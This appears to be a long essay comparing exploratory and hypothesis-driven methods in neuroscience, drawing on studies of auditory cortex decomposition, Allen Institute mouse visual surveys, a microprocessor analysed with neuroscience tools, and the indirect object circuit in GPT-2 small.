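One difficulty is that researchers usually play only a few kinds of sound, chosen to test a particular hypothesis. If a voxel responds more to melodies than to bursts of noise, its neurons may be selective for music, or they may respond to anything with a pitch, including a spoken vowel. Researchers can't tell which unless they also play sounds that separate the two, and the neurons might respond to many other properties that the researchers haven't thought of.

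The other problem is that a voxel adds up the activity of all its neurons. If neurons that respond only to music share a voxel with neurons that respond to any pitched sound, the voxel will also respond to speech, and its preference for music will look weak.

Researchers had already tested the hypothesis of music selectivity. In its summary of the study, the McDermott Lab says that earlier work, including unpublished work from the lab, had not revealed clear evidence for it. Researchers could not tell from these weak results whether the hypothesis was false or voxels were the wrong units to analyze, which is the ambiguity that Duhem described.

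### Factoring the responses

Ten people lay in the scanner and listened to the sounds, which included a man speaking, a flushing toilet, a barking dog and a pop song. The team kept the 11,065 voxels that responded reliably and arranged their average responses in a matrix D, with one row per sound and one column per voxel. It then looked for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to D:

D ≈ R W

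Each column of R is one component's response profile, which shows how strongly it responds to each of the 165 sounds. The matching row of W holds that component's weights, which give its contribution to each voxel. The team hoped that each component would correspond to a population of neurons with similar preferences, even if those neurons shared all their voxels with other populations.

The difficulty is that many different pairs of matrices have the same product. Take an invented experiment with three sounds and four voxels:

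| Response to | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flute melody | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Spoken sentence | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Drum solo | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

A researcher could explain these numbers with a pitch component and a music component, or with two others, X and Y:

| Component | Melody | Sentence | Drum solo | Weights in voxels 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4, 0, 0, 2 |
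| Music | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 4, 0, 1 |
| X | 1 | ½ | ½ | 4, 4, 0, 3 |
| Y | 0 | ½ | −½ | 4, −4, 0, 1 |

Both pairs reproduce the data exactly. Voxel 4's response to the sentence, for example, is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 with the first pair and 3 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 2 with the second. But they suggest different things about the brain. With X and Y, the researcher would report one population that responds to everything, and most of all to melodies, and another that speech excites and drums suppress. There are infinitely many further pairs, because for any invertible matrix T,

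R W = (R T⁻¹)(T W).

Recording more voxels would not remove the ambiguity, since the same T works however many columns W has.

The researcher has to add an assumption to choose one factorisation. Norman-Haignere and colleagues assumed that each component's weights across all the voxels do not follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). A sum of independent random quantities tends to be closer to a bell curve than the quantities themselves. X's weights are the pitch weights plus the music weights, and Y's are the pitch weights minus the music weights, so over thousands of voxels X and Y should look more Gaussian than the components they mix. There is a hint of this even with four voxels, where half of the pitch and music weights are zero but only a quarter of the X and Y weights are.

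The team measured the departure from a bell curve by

J(y) = H(y_Gauss) − H(y),

where y is a component's set of weights, H is entropy, and y_Gauss is a Gaussian variable with the same variance as y. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so J is zero for a bell curve and positive for anything else. After reducing the data to a chosen number of dimensions, the team rotated the components, two at a time, until no rotation could raise the total J any further.

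If the true weights had been Gaussian, every rotation would have scored the same, and the method would have had no basis for choosing. The team therefore checked the weights on independent data and found that all six components were more skewed and more sparse than a bell curve. It suggests that this is because neurons with similar preferences cluster together, so that each population contributes strongly to only a few voxels. A second algorithm, which used another family of distributions and allowed the weights to be correlated, gave very similar components. The assumption therefore fits the data well, though a good fit doesn't prove that each component is a single population of neurons. (Sparse autoencoders need their assumption of sparsity for the same reason.)

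### The six components

The team chose the number of components, the only free parameter, by cross-validation, testing how well the model predicted responses left out of the fit. Six components gave the best predictions, and further components mostly fitted noise that did not recur from one scan to the next. The six explained more than 80% of the replicable variance, the part of the variation between responses that recurs across scans, and reduced 1.8 million numbers to about 67,000. The team warns against concluding that auditory cortex has only six dimensions, because the count also depends on the scanner's resolution, the noise and the variety of the sounds.

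The researchers waited until this point to look at which sounds each component responded to. Components 1 and 2 preferred low and high frequencies, and their weights were largest in the parts of primary auditory cortex that earlier studies had linked to those frequencies. This was a useful check, since the method had recovered a well-established fact that wasn't built into it. Component 3 responded most to sounds that change rapidly, and component 4 to sounds with a pitch. Standard acoustic measures explained 67% to 86% of the variation in these four components.

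The acoustic measures did much worse on components 5 and 6. Online listeners had sorted the sounds into 11 categories, and those labels explained more than 80% of the variation in these two components, with the acoustic measures adding little. Component 5 responded to speech. Its response to foreign languages was at least as strong as its response to English, although all the participants were native English speakers, so it seems to respond to the sound structure of speech rather than its meaning. Component 6 responded to music. Listeners had classified 28 of the 30 sounds that produced its strongest responses as music, and the other two were wind chimes and a ringtone.

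The profiles were stable. They correlated at 0.88 or more between independent scans, except for component 3, which correlated at 0.70. When the team repeated the analysis on random sets of 100 sounds, the median correlation with the original profiles was above 0.95 for every component. Each component's weights also fell in similar places in different people, even though the algorithm was not given voxel locations.

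Voxel 4 in the invented example shows how ordinary analysis could miss the music component. It contains music-selective neurons, but it responds twice as strongly to the sentence as to the drum solo, so a researcher would probably call it a pitch voxel. The real data had a milder version of this problem. In the tenth of voxels with the most significant weights on component 6, that component made up only 0.49 of the total weight, and the pitch component made up another 0.20. The speech component made up 0.70 of the weight in its corresponding voxels, which explains why researchers had found speech selectivity in raw voxels more easily. When the team selected voxels for their preference for music, as a standard study would, the voxels' responses fell off gradually from music to other sounds, whereas component 6's response was nearly all-or-none.

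### Testing the music component

The researchers named component 6 after seeing its profile, so "music" was still a hypothesis. They tested it in a second experiment with eight of the original participants. They cut recordings of big-band music and German speech into 30-millisecond pieces and shuffled them, keeping the joins smooth. Shuffling preserves the brief sounds but destroys melody, rhythm and syllables. If component 6 had responded to instrument timbre, for example, shuffling should have made little difference.

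The team used the voxel weights from the first experiment to calculate how each component responded to the new recordings. Component 6 responded much more to intact than to shuffled music, component 5 did the same for speech, and the other four responded almost equally to intact and shuffled sounds. This was a confirmatory test on sounds that had not been used to form the claim, and the team could design it only because the decomposition had produced a specific claim to test.

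The original participants had no formal musical training in the five years before the scan, but they might have had earlier lessons that produced the selectivity. *Music-selective neural populations arise without musical training* (Boebinger, Norman-Haignere and colleagues, 2021) measured responses to 192 natural sounds in ten people with almost no training and ten musicians. Music selectivity was clearly present in the group with almost no training. The music-selective populations also responded strongly to unfamiliar genres and to music with rhythm but little pitch. Component 6 might have been a melody detector, since wind chimes and ringtones are melodic, but the strong response to music with little pitch is evidence against that. The study came from the same laboratory and used the same kind of decomposition, so it tested the finding on new people more than it tested the method.

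*Discerning the functional networks behind processing of music and speech*, a separate fMRI study of 33 musicians and non-musicians, provides some support. It reports regions particularly sensitive to music in the planum polare and planum temporale, which lie in front of and behind primary auditory cortex and are where component 6 was strongest. But it found music-sensitive regions especially in the right hemisphere, while Norman-Haignere and colleagues found no significant difference between hemispheres and only a slight trend towards the left for component 6.

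### A song component

Norman-Haignere, Feather and colleagues (2022) put the decomposition to a harder test in *A neural population selective for song in human auditory cortex*. They played the same 165 sounds to 15 patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for clinical reasons. Such electrodes measure activity at much finer resolution in time and space than fMRI does, but they cover only the places that doctors need to monitor. The team used 272 electrodes and again factored the responses, this time assuming that sounds almost always raise activity above its level in silence, that strong responses are rare, and that responses change smoothly over time.

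The data supported about 15 components, ten of them particularly reliable. Speech and music components appeared again, in new people and under different assumptions, although the music component also responded somewhat to speech. Another component, which was unexpected, responded strongly to every piece of music with singing and hardly at all to speech or instrumental music. Its response to sung music was larger than the sum of its responses to speech and to instrumental music. The model already describes each electrode as a weighted sum of components, so the speech and music components would have been enough if electrodes had responded to songs only because songs contain both words and music.

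The singing in these recordings always had instrumental backing, so a population that responds to a voice and instruments together might look much like one that responds to song. The team did exclude the simpler explanation that the song component was responding to the sounds' frequency content and how it varied over time. They played ten of the patients 36 new natural sounds and 36 synthetic sounds matched to them in those properties. With the electrode weights held fixed, the component responded almost exclusively to natural singing, though only two of the new sounds contained any. Without using decomposition, the team also found seven individual electrodes, in three patients, that were selective for song, and each showed the same preference in independent data.

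Once the researchers had identified song as a category, they could search for it directly. They used regression to find the weighted sum of electrodes that came closest to a yes/no response to singing, and tested it on sounds left out of the fit. This hypothesis-driven search also found song selectivity, without assuming anything about sparsity or smoothness, and it was more sensitive than the exploratory decomposition. When the team discarded all the data from the three patients with song-selective electrodes, leaving 150 electrodes, the decomposition no longer produced a song component, but the hypothesis-driven search still found song selectivity. The search did not find it in a standard acoustic description of the sounds, so the regression does not simply find song selectivity in any data.

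The exploratory design was therefore better for discovering the category, although the hypothesis-driven design detected it better once it was known. A category's absence from a decomposition is weak evidence that the brain does not represent it. A researcher who had only the smaller dataset and relied on the decomposition might have concluded that the brain has no song-selective population.

The electrode data also changed the interpretation of the 2015 result. The new components predicted more than 95% of the explainable variation in the earlier speech and music components, but the earlier components could not account for the song component. Although the fMRI music component was a better unit of analysis than the voxel, the electrode data have already divided it further, probably because it combines several neural populations that the scanner can't separate.

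### How much "hypothesis-free" covers

The phrase "hypothesis-free" in the 2015 title accurately describes one step, the matrix factorization, but the researchers made choices at every other step. The factorization algorithm used no information about sound categories or voxel positions, so neither could have biased the components directly.

The researchers began with 280 everyday sounds, removed those that listeners could not easily recognise, and kept the 160 that people said they heard most often. They then added five clips of foreign speech to separate the sound of speech from its meaning, a choice that reflected a hypothesis about what might matter. Every sound lasted two seconds. None varied in location, so the team could not have found neurons that track where a sound comes from. They also could not have found a song component if the set had contained no songs.

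The researchers also chose a linear model, which was reasonable because blood flow is thought to follow neural activity roughly linearly. They chose to represent each voxel's response to a sound by a single average. The electrode recordings kept the timing, and the 2022 team used them to separate two speech components that respond at different moments within an utterance but look almost identical on average. Finally, the non-Gaussian criterion determined which of the infinitely many factorisations the researchers would interpret. These choices don't make the music finding less credible, because the team later tested it with other sounds and another instrument. But the researchers had fixed the form of description in advance, and left open which response profiles would appear within it.

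### Faces, where the guess was good

An earlier discovery by Kanwisher, McDermott and Marvin Chun began with a hypothesis. In 1997 they compared brain responses to photographs of faces and of common objects. In 12 of 15 people they found a region on the underside of the brain, now called the fusiform face area, that responded more to faces. They then tested other explanations one at a time in the same region, comparing intact faces with scrambled ones, and faces with houses and with hands, and it responded more to the intact faces in every comparison.

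Faces were a good guess because some patients with brain damage lose the ability to recognise faces but can still recognise other things, and physiologists had found cells in monkeys that respond to faces. The guess worked because face-selective neurons cluster tightly enough to dominate whole voxels, so a simple comparison could reveal them. Music was also a good guess, but music-selective neurons share voxels with other neurons, and the same kind of comparison gave weak results.

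Researchers who test for one selectivity at a time can miss others, even when many of their guesses are right. In 2022 Meenakshi Khosla, Apurva Ratan Murty and Kanwisher applied voxel decomposition to visual cortex, using responses to thousands of photographs. They recovered components for faces, places, bodies and words, which researchers had already found by testing for them, and an unexpected component for food.

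## Surveys of mouse visual cortex, and a microprocessor as a check on them

A brain scanner records every voxel in its field of view, including those that respond to nothing. Researchers who record single neurons have usually been more selective. In the procedure that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel made famous in 1959, a researcher lowers an electrode into visual cortex until it detects a neuron's activity. She moves a bar or a grating (a pattern of parallel stripes) around a screen, changing its angle, width and speed until the neuron fires vigorously, then measures how the response falls off on either side of the best setting. If nothing makes the neuron fire, she moves on to another neuron. As de Vries, Siegle and colleagues (2023) note in *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory*, much of the foundational work on vision rests on stimuli tuned by hand to individual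 neurons, usually in one brain area at a time.

This procedure favours neurons that fit the theory behind the stimulus. Suppose 30% of the neurons in an area respond to oriented stripes as the theory predicts. The researcher keeps nine in ten of these, because her stripes make them fire, and one in ten of the others. Out of every 100 neurons she finds, she keeps 27 that fit and 7 that don't, so 79% of her sample supports the theory. Each measurement may be accurate, but the sample misrepresents the area, and recording more neurons in the same way would only make her more confident in the wrong figure. She can't correct it later unless she counted the neurons she passed over. By 2006 the theorists Bruno Olshausen and David Field were asking in print what "the other 85%" of primary visual cortex was doing.

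### A survey with a fixed set of stimuli

The Allen Institute in Seattle set up the Allen Brain Observatory to record neurons without choosing them by hand. In its first survey, published in 2020, the team recorded nearly 60,000 neurons in 243 adult mice, across six visual areas and four layers of the cortex. The team used 12 lines of mice, genetically modified so that chosen populations of neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when the neuron is active, and filmed the glow through a microscope. The mice were awake and had no task. Their heads were held still, but they could run on a disc when they liked.

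The team drew all its stimuli from a fixed set. Still gratings came in six orientations, five stripe widths and four stripe positions, making 120 patterns. Other gratings drifted in eight directions at five rates. The mice also saw photographs of natural scenes, film clips, small spots and a plain grey screen. The team repeated each stimulus many times. For example, it showed each photograph 50 times, for a quarter of a second each time. The team did not adjust the stimuli to suit individual neurons, and a neuron that did not respond to any stimulus stayed in the dataset if the software could find it in the recording.

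The team then measured how reliably each neuron responded to each kind of stimulus, and grouped neurons with similar patterns of reliability. For example, a neuron that responds consistently to films but erratically to gratings belongs in a different class from one that responds consistently to both. Most classes responded to particular subsets of the stimuli. The largest class did not respond reliably to any of them, and it grew progressively from primary visual cortex to the higher areas. The classes also revealed some organisation among the areas, since the areas that probably belong to the dorsal pathway specialised in visual motion.

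The team checked its classification against models of visual responses, including one built from wavelets, which are small patches of stripes. In the textbook account, a neuron in primary visual cortex compares part of the image with such a patch and fires more the better they match. Technology Networks reported the failure of this account under the headline *Nine out of ten visual neurons don't work the way we thought*. Nine in ten should not be read as the share of neurons that were unresponsive, because a neuron can depart from the textbook account in two ways. It may respond reliably to nothing in the set, or it may still be a visual neuron that responds reliably to films, but in a way that a patch of stripes doesn't predict.

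It is harder to say what the unresponsive neurons do. They may respond to things the mice never saw, or only when a mouse has a reason to look. They may carry information as a group that none of them carries alone. Some may have fired too weakly for the microscope to pick up, since it detects the glow of a protein and not the electrical spikes. A fixed set of stimuli avoids the bias of hand-picking, but a neuron that prefers something outside the set will appear to have no preference. The survey therefore showed that a list of standard visual features is incomplete and gave a rough idea of how many neurons it leaves out, but did not identify the missing features.

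### Questions the survey team did not ask

The team published a second survey in 2021, this time using Neuropixels probes, silicon needles that pick up spikes directly from many neurons at once. The team itself used the data to study how signals travel through the hierarchy of visual areas in the thalamus and cortex. De Vries and colleagues count over 40,000 units in this survey, from more than 14 brain regions. They write "units" because a probe records overlapping spikes from many cells, and software has to decide which spikes came from the same cell. When another group ran six such programs on one session, more than 1,000 units were found by only one program, and just 73 by five or more. Comparison with simulated recordings suggested that the disagreement was less serious than it looked. Still, even the single neuron, the most obvious unit in neuroscience, is identified partly through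 analysis.

De Vries and colleagues say that the Allen Institute collects its surveys without a specific hypothesis so that others can use them for many purposes. By the end of 2022, researchers at 50 institutions had led 104 papers and preprints that reanalysed the two surveys. One group used the Neuropixels data to study adaptation, the weakening of a neuron's response to a recently shown stimulus. In 2,365 neurons, showing a grating once reduced the response to the same grating for up to eight trials, or 22 seconds, even though other stimuli came in between. All six cortical areas showed this long adaptation, whereas the visual areas of the thalamus recovered after one or two trials. The survey team had not planned for this question, but the group could study it because the mice had seen the same gratings repeatedly, with others in between.

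Other groups used incidental recordings from the hippocampus, a region associated with memory, which each probe passed through on its way from visual cortex to the thalamus. One group found hippocampal neurons that fired at particular moments of a film, often as robustly as neurons in visual cortex did. When the frames were shuffled, these responses disappeared in the hippocampus but not in visual cortex. A researcher who planned an experiment on vision would have had no reason to analyse the hippocampus, and would have discarded these recordings.

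Some of the 104 papers instead used the surveys to test ideas that came from elsewhere. One group trained artificial networks to predict what comes next in a film, and asked whether a single network could reproduce both of the visual system's main pathways, the ventral and the dorsal. A network with one internal pathway came to resemble only the mouse's ventral areas, while a network with two parallel pathways developed one pathway resembling the ventral areas and another resembling the dorsal areas. The mouse recordings provided a confirmatory test because they had played no part in building the networks. This independence gets harder to guarantee as more people study a public dataset, because researchers who have read dozens of papers about it already know some of what it shows when they form their hypotheses.

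The Allen surveys were also unusually large, standardised and well documented, so the absence of a hypothesis may not explain all of this. De Vries and colleagues found that other researchers had reused 28 of the 150 datasets in CRCNS, an older public repository whose contributors follow no common format. The comparison can't separate the effect of format from the effects of size and breadth, but it does suggest that a laboratory shouldn't expect others to find things in its recordings just because it has published them.

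### Adding the wiring

Francis Crick wrote in 1979 that it was no use asking for the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, came close to providing both. They recorded the activity of about 75,000 excitatory neurons in four visual areas of one mouse while it watched roughly 84 minutes of video per session, mostly clips from films, sports footage and a virtual world. They then cut the same block of tissue into almost 28,000 slices, photographed them with electron microscopes over six months, and traced the wiring by computer. The block contained more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another.

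One of the first results concerned an existing hypothesis that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, a pattern called like-to-like wiring. Earlier experiments on small numbers of cells had suggested it. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) tested it on thousands of pairs of neurons and found that it holds across layers of the cortex and between areas. The broad measurement showed how far an old concept extends, which experiments on a few cells at a time could not do, though it did not reveal a new one. The data come from a single mouse, however, and the team had corrected the automatic tracing by hand for only some of the neurons.

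The choice of videos also broke with the older practice. Bae and colleagues wanted enough natural variety to train a neural network that predicts each neuron's response to any video. Researchers can then use the network to search for a neuron's preferred stimulus, with fewer assumptions than if they started from bars and gratings. The team also included 20 minutes of artificial patterns so that others could compare the neurons with those in earlier studies.

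### Classes or a continuum

Dyballa, Field and colleagues (2026), in *Functional organization and natural scene responses across mouse visual cortical areas*, reanalysed the Neuropixels recordings using a method they call the encoding manifold. An algorithm places each neuron at a point in a space so that neighbours respond to similar stimuli with a similar time course. The team gave the algorithm only the responses to gratings and withheld each neuron's cortical layer, its spike shape (which roughly separates excitatory cells from inhibitory ones) and its responses to photographs.

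The team coloured the points by layer and spike shape, and both varied systematically across the map. This was a check on the method, because the algorithm had not been given either property. The team then coloured the points by response to natural scenes and found a pattern it describes as surprising. Neurons that preferred natural scenes to gratings responded best, among gratings, to those with very wide or very narrow stripes, while neurons that responded best to gratings preferred stripes of intermediate width. The pattern appeared in primary visual cortex and in all five higher areas.

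The team could find this only because they had recorded the same neurons' responses to both photographs and gratings of five widths. The result also suggests how hand-tuning could have misled people. An experimenter who used medium-width stripes to search for neurons would have found mainly ones that respond well to gratings, and might have concluded that gratings describe well what visual cortex responds to.

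The map was continuous in all six areas, with neurons spread evenly over it, although the same method had produced separate clusters for the retina that matched its known cell types. The Allen team had sorted its neurons into classes, but this doesn't contradict the continuous map, because the team compared how reliably neurons respond to each kind of stimulus, while Dyballa and colleagues compared the responses themselves. Still, a clustering program can divide even a continuum into groups, so researchers should be cautious about treating the classes as natural kinds of neuron. Dyballa and colleagues allow that untried stimuli, such as coloured ones, might reveal clusters or larger differences between areas.

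### A chip with known workings

In every study so far, researchers had to judge their analyses without knowing how the cortex works. Buice, one of the scientists behind the first Allen survey, told Technology Networks that its goal was to learn how the cortex computes, with vision only as the example. He compared this to asking how a computer runs programs in general. Jonas and Kording had already used neuroscientists' methods to study that question in an actual computer, in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017).

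Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out the connections of all 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches it is built from, accurately enough to simulate it. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor and wire without noise, and disable any part. For behaviour, they had the chip start up the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

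They also knew what a good answer would look like, because engineering students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and the decoded instruction switches on other parts of the chip. For example, an instruction may make the chip add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores that hold one number each. An arithmetic unit adds them with a circuit called an adder. The adder is made of simpler adders for single binary digits, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. If the methods of neuroscience work, they should lead at least some way towards this description.

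### Removing one transistor at a time

Neuroscientists learn what a brain area does partly by seeing what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording disabled the microprocessor's transistors one by one and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling any one of the other 385 stopped one or two. A researcher might call some of those 385 *Donkey Kong* transistors, since only *Donkey Kong* fails without them.

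These findings are all correct about cause and effect, but the interpretation is wrong because no transistor on the chip is specific to *Donkey Kong*. Each helps carry out a simple function, such as addition, and perhaps only *Donkey Kong*, of the three games tested, requires that function in that form while starting up. A fourth game might require it too. The experimenter has correctly answered 10,530 yes/no questions (3,510 transistors times three games), but which game a transistor is for is a poor question to ask about a processor. Someone who switches off a language model's attention heads and checks which tasks fail can make the same mistake.

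### Tuning curves, rhythms and components

Jonas and Kording next treated each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike, and plotted how often it spiked against the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, with curves much like those in papers on visual cortex. None of the five they show is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the picture and the computation change from one stage of a game to another. An experimenter who had only the curves could easily have mistaken these transistors for brightness detectors.

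Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms that differed between regions. They had the kind of frequency spectrum that some neuroscientists take as a sign that the brain organises itself near a critical point. That idea does not explain how a processor works. The rhythms are by-products of its computation and reveal little about how information flows through it.

They also tried Granger causality, a method for inferring which region influences which. Region X "Granger-causes" region Y if the past of X and Y together predicts Y's future better than the past of Y alone. The method correctly showed that the decoder influences the chip's status bits and that the registers influence the accumulator, where the results of arithmetic go. But it also showed communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently during *Donkey Kong*, and it missed the accumulator's influence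 on the registers during *Pitfall*. Nothing in the output distinguished the true findings from the false ones, so Jonas and Kording could tell them apart only because they already knew how the chip works.

Finally, they recorded all 3,510 transistors together and factored the recording into six components, much as Norman-Haignere and colleagues had factored the responses of auditory cortex. They then compared the components with 25 signals of known purpose. Two components followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it. The factorisation had recovered real variables without any labels. But these signals coordinate the chip's operations, and researchers can learn little from them about how it processes information. A researcher without the list of 25 might also have been unable to identify the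 components.

One of Jonas and Kording's own earlier analyses did better than they acknowledge. An algorithm that sorted transistors by their connections had divided part of the chip into several "types". They call the result superficially impressive, since the chip's transistors are all of one physical type. But one of the algorithm's types contained the transistors that hold the chip's state from one clock tick to the next, another controlled access to three registers, and two more mostly contained transistors that invert a signal. An engineer would recognise these roles, and a researcher who followed them up might have arrived at the idea of a register.

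Although the data were complete, the analyses still fell far short of the description that students learn, because they lacked the right concepts. An adder, for example, is a group of transistors that makes sense only to someone who thinks of voltages as binary digits. A researcher who relates single transistors to pixels and games has chosen the wrong units and the wrong variables, and more hours of recording would not change that. The failure isn't evidence in favour of guessing, either. Jonas and Kording write that the right structure would be fairly easy to test if we had a way of hypothesising it, and that a search for an adder might succeed if the researcher understood binary code and could control the inputs of one part of the chip. They think that guessing and testing may eventually produce the right model of the brain if the brain is simple, but may never do so if it isn't.

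### How far the chip result carries over

Benster notes in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that the article was controversial. An obvious complaint is that three games are a very poor set of stimuli. With three yes/no results per transistor, the lesion study could sort the transistors into at most eight groups. Nearly nine in ten fell into two of these groups, so the study yielded less than 1.7 bits about each transistor. No analysis could have recovered the design of a processor from so little information. The recordings contained far more numbers, but the simulator was too slow to play a game through, so they covered only the start-up of each game, and the chip never did most of what it can do.

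Jonas and Kording accept much of this. They say that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, and that someone could write programs to make it do so. They kept to games because neuroscientists can't make a brain perform one operation in isolation. That reason doesn't apply to a researcher who studies a language model, since she can write inputs that require addition and almost nothing else. For her, the main lesson of the study is to vary the inputs as carefully as she records the activations.

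Jonas and Kording, who describe their study as a check on the naïve use of these methods, also applied each analysis without following up what it suggested. A careful experimenter would have continued. For example, a neuroscientist who believed that some transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong* could have tried other games and soon abandoned the idea. Norman-Haignere and colleagues, by contrast, scanned people again with shuffled music before they relied on their music component. The chip study shows how misleading a first pass can be, but not how quickly further exploration and testing would have corrected the errors.

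Another objection is that chips aren't brains. The brain is noisy and massively parallel, and it can often compensate for damage, whereas the loss of one transistor can stop the whole chip from working. A typical neuron also has far more inputs than a transistor. Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small, deterministic and built from one kind of part. They concede that tuning curves may suit the brain better, because its areas are more strongly specialised, though they suspect this specialisation may be partly an illusion.

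A processor is also a general-purpose machine, which weakens the comparison more than its size or lack of noise does. The rules of *Donkey Kong* are in the program, which the chip reads from memory, so the transistors contain nothing about the game and none of them could have the specific function of running it. A visual cortex or a trained network stores much of the information about its task in its own connections, so a neuron that responds to faces may really have the function of detecting them.

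### Artificial networks as a testing ground

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) agrees that neuroscientists should test their tools, but proposes testing them on artificial neural networks instead of a microprocessor. These networks learn their tasks, as brains do, and their units add up weighted inputs roughly as neurons do. Networks trained to recognise objects also predict activity in the visual cortex of primates. Researchers can record and alter everything inside a network, as they can with the chip. Lindsay argues that the networks needn't work as the brain does, as long as they don't violate the assumptions built into the tool being tested.

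The drawback is that nobody knows how a trained network works either, but Lindsay considers this an advantage. A scientist who knows the answer beforehand may read it into her results. If she tests methods on simple artificial data, she will also tend to favour those that find the kind of simple mechanism she expected. A method that leads her to a mechanism nobody had thought of has passed a harder test. Feeling that she understands the mechanism isn't enough to show that it is real, and Lindsay quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's remark that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". The scientist therefore uses the analysis to form a hypothesis, then runs an experiment on the network that could refute it.

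Some neuroscience tools have already done badly when tested on artificial networks. Lindsay cites several studies in which the tuning of single units mattered much less to performance than neuroscientists would expect, having assumed for decades that a sharply tuned neuron matters to the function of its area. In some cases strong selectivity went with worse performance. Another study examined a popular method that compares two systems by which stimuli each treats as similar. The method's results depended partly on network features unrelated to how the networks solved the task, while an analysis of how activity changes over time gave more consistent results.

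Lindsay's procedure is better at catching false claims than at revealing omissions. If an analysis of a trained network suggests three mechanisms and experiments support all three, the researcher still doesn't know whether there is a fourth. On the chip, she could check her findings against the full design and count the parts she had missed.

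## The indirect object circuit: testing roles one by one or mapping them all

Researchers have no full design of any trained language model to check their findings against, but they do have a detailed account of how one small model performs one task, which they have been retesting since 2022. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, identifies who receives something in a sentence. At one step, they had to guess which variable the model uses and write new sentences to test each guess. Variengien later mapped the same step without choosing a variable first, so both experimental designs have been tried on the same attention heads.

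### From the output back to the names

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification. It can be solved by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. The team generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the model's preference by the logit difference, its raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

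The model has 144 attention heads. At each word, a head computes a query and compares it with the keys of that word and every earlier word. It then copies information, called the value, mainly from the words whose keys best match the query. To understand a head, a researcher has to find out where it attends, what it copies, and which earlier heads affect either.

The team started at the output. They replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names, recorded the change in the logit difference, and did the same for every other head. Then they looked for the heads that feed the ones they had found, and so on back to the names. These sweeps over all the heads were exploratory. The team ended up with a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Its main steps are:

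- At the second "John", duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before.
- At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) collect information from the second "John" and pass it on.
- Also at "to", name mover heads use that information to avoid "John", attend to "Mary" and copy "Mary" to the output.

Previous token heads support the induction heads, and negative name movers lower the score of whichever name they attend to. The team found the seventh class, backup name movers, unexpectedly. They knocked out all three name movers at once, replacing each head's activation with its average over the three-name sentences, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads had taken over. An experimenter who tested only whether the model needs its name movers would have concluded that it doesn't, and might have dropped the most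 informative heads in the circuit.

When the team knocked out everything except the circuit, 87% of the logit difference remained. They also searched for groups of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently. Removing random groups or whole classes of heads showed little difference, but an optimised search found groups for which the two differed by as much as 3.09. The circuit is therefore missing something that the team could not identify. They also left the layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers out of their analysis, although the model fails at the task without them.

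### One signal, four descriptions

The S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries. When the team patched that connection, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads could be passing on at least four kinds of information, all of which pick out the same word in the example. The third column gives invented sentences that would distinguish between them (positions count the comma as a word).

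| Property | In the original sentence | A sentence that changes only this property |
|---|---|---|
| The name itself | "John" | When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to |
| Absolute position of its first occurrence | 4th word | Later that day, when Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to |
| Distance between its two occurrences | 6 words | When Mary and John went to the new grocery store, John gave a drink to |
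| Rank among the names | 2nd name | While at work John and Mary ate lunch, John gave a drink to |

To test a property, a researcher patches in the S-inhibition heads' activations from a sentence where that property is altered and checks whether the model's preference for "Mary" changes. She needs a separate set of sentences for each property she thinks of.

Wang and colleagues altered the names and the order of the first two names. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps "John" as the repeated name but moves its first occurrence to where "Mary" was. By combining such changes they got six datasets, and the logit differences after patching were:

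| Repeated name in the altered sentence | First occurrence in the original place | First occurrence in the other name's place |
|---|---|---|
| "John", as in the original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| "Mary" | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative number means that the model now prefers "John". The six results are close to a simple sum,

logit difference ≈ 2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_tok,

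where S_pos is 1 if the position is the original one and −1 if it is swapped, and S_tok is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. So the heads pass on both the name and something about its position, and position matters more than twice as much. If the team had tested only the name, they would have seen the logit difference fall from 3.55 to 2.45, a clear positive result, and might have stopped there with the less important half of the answer.

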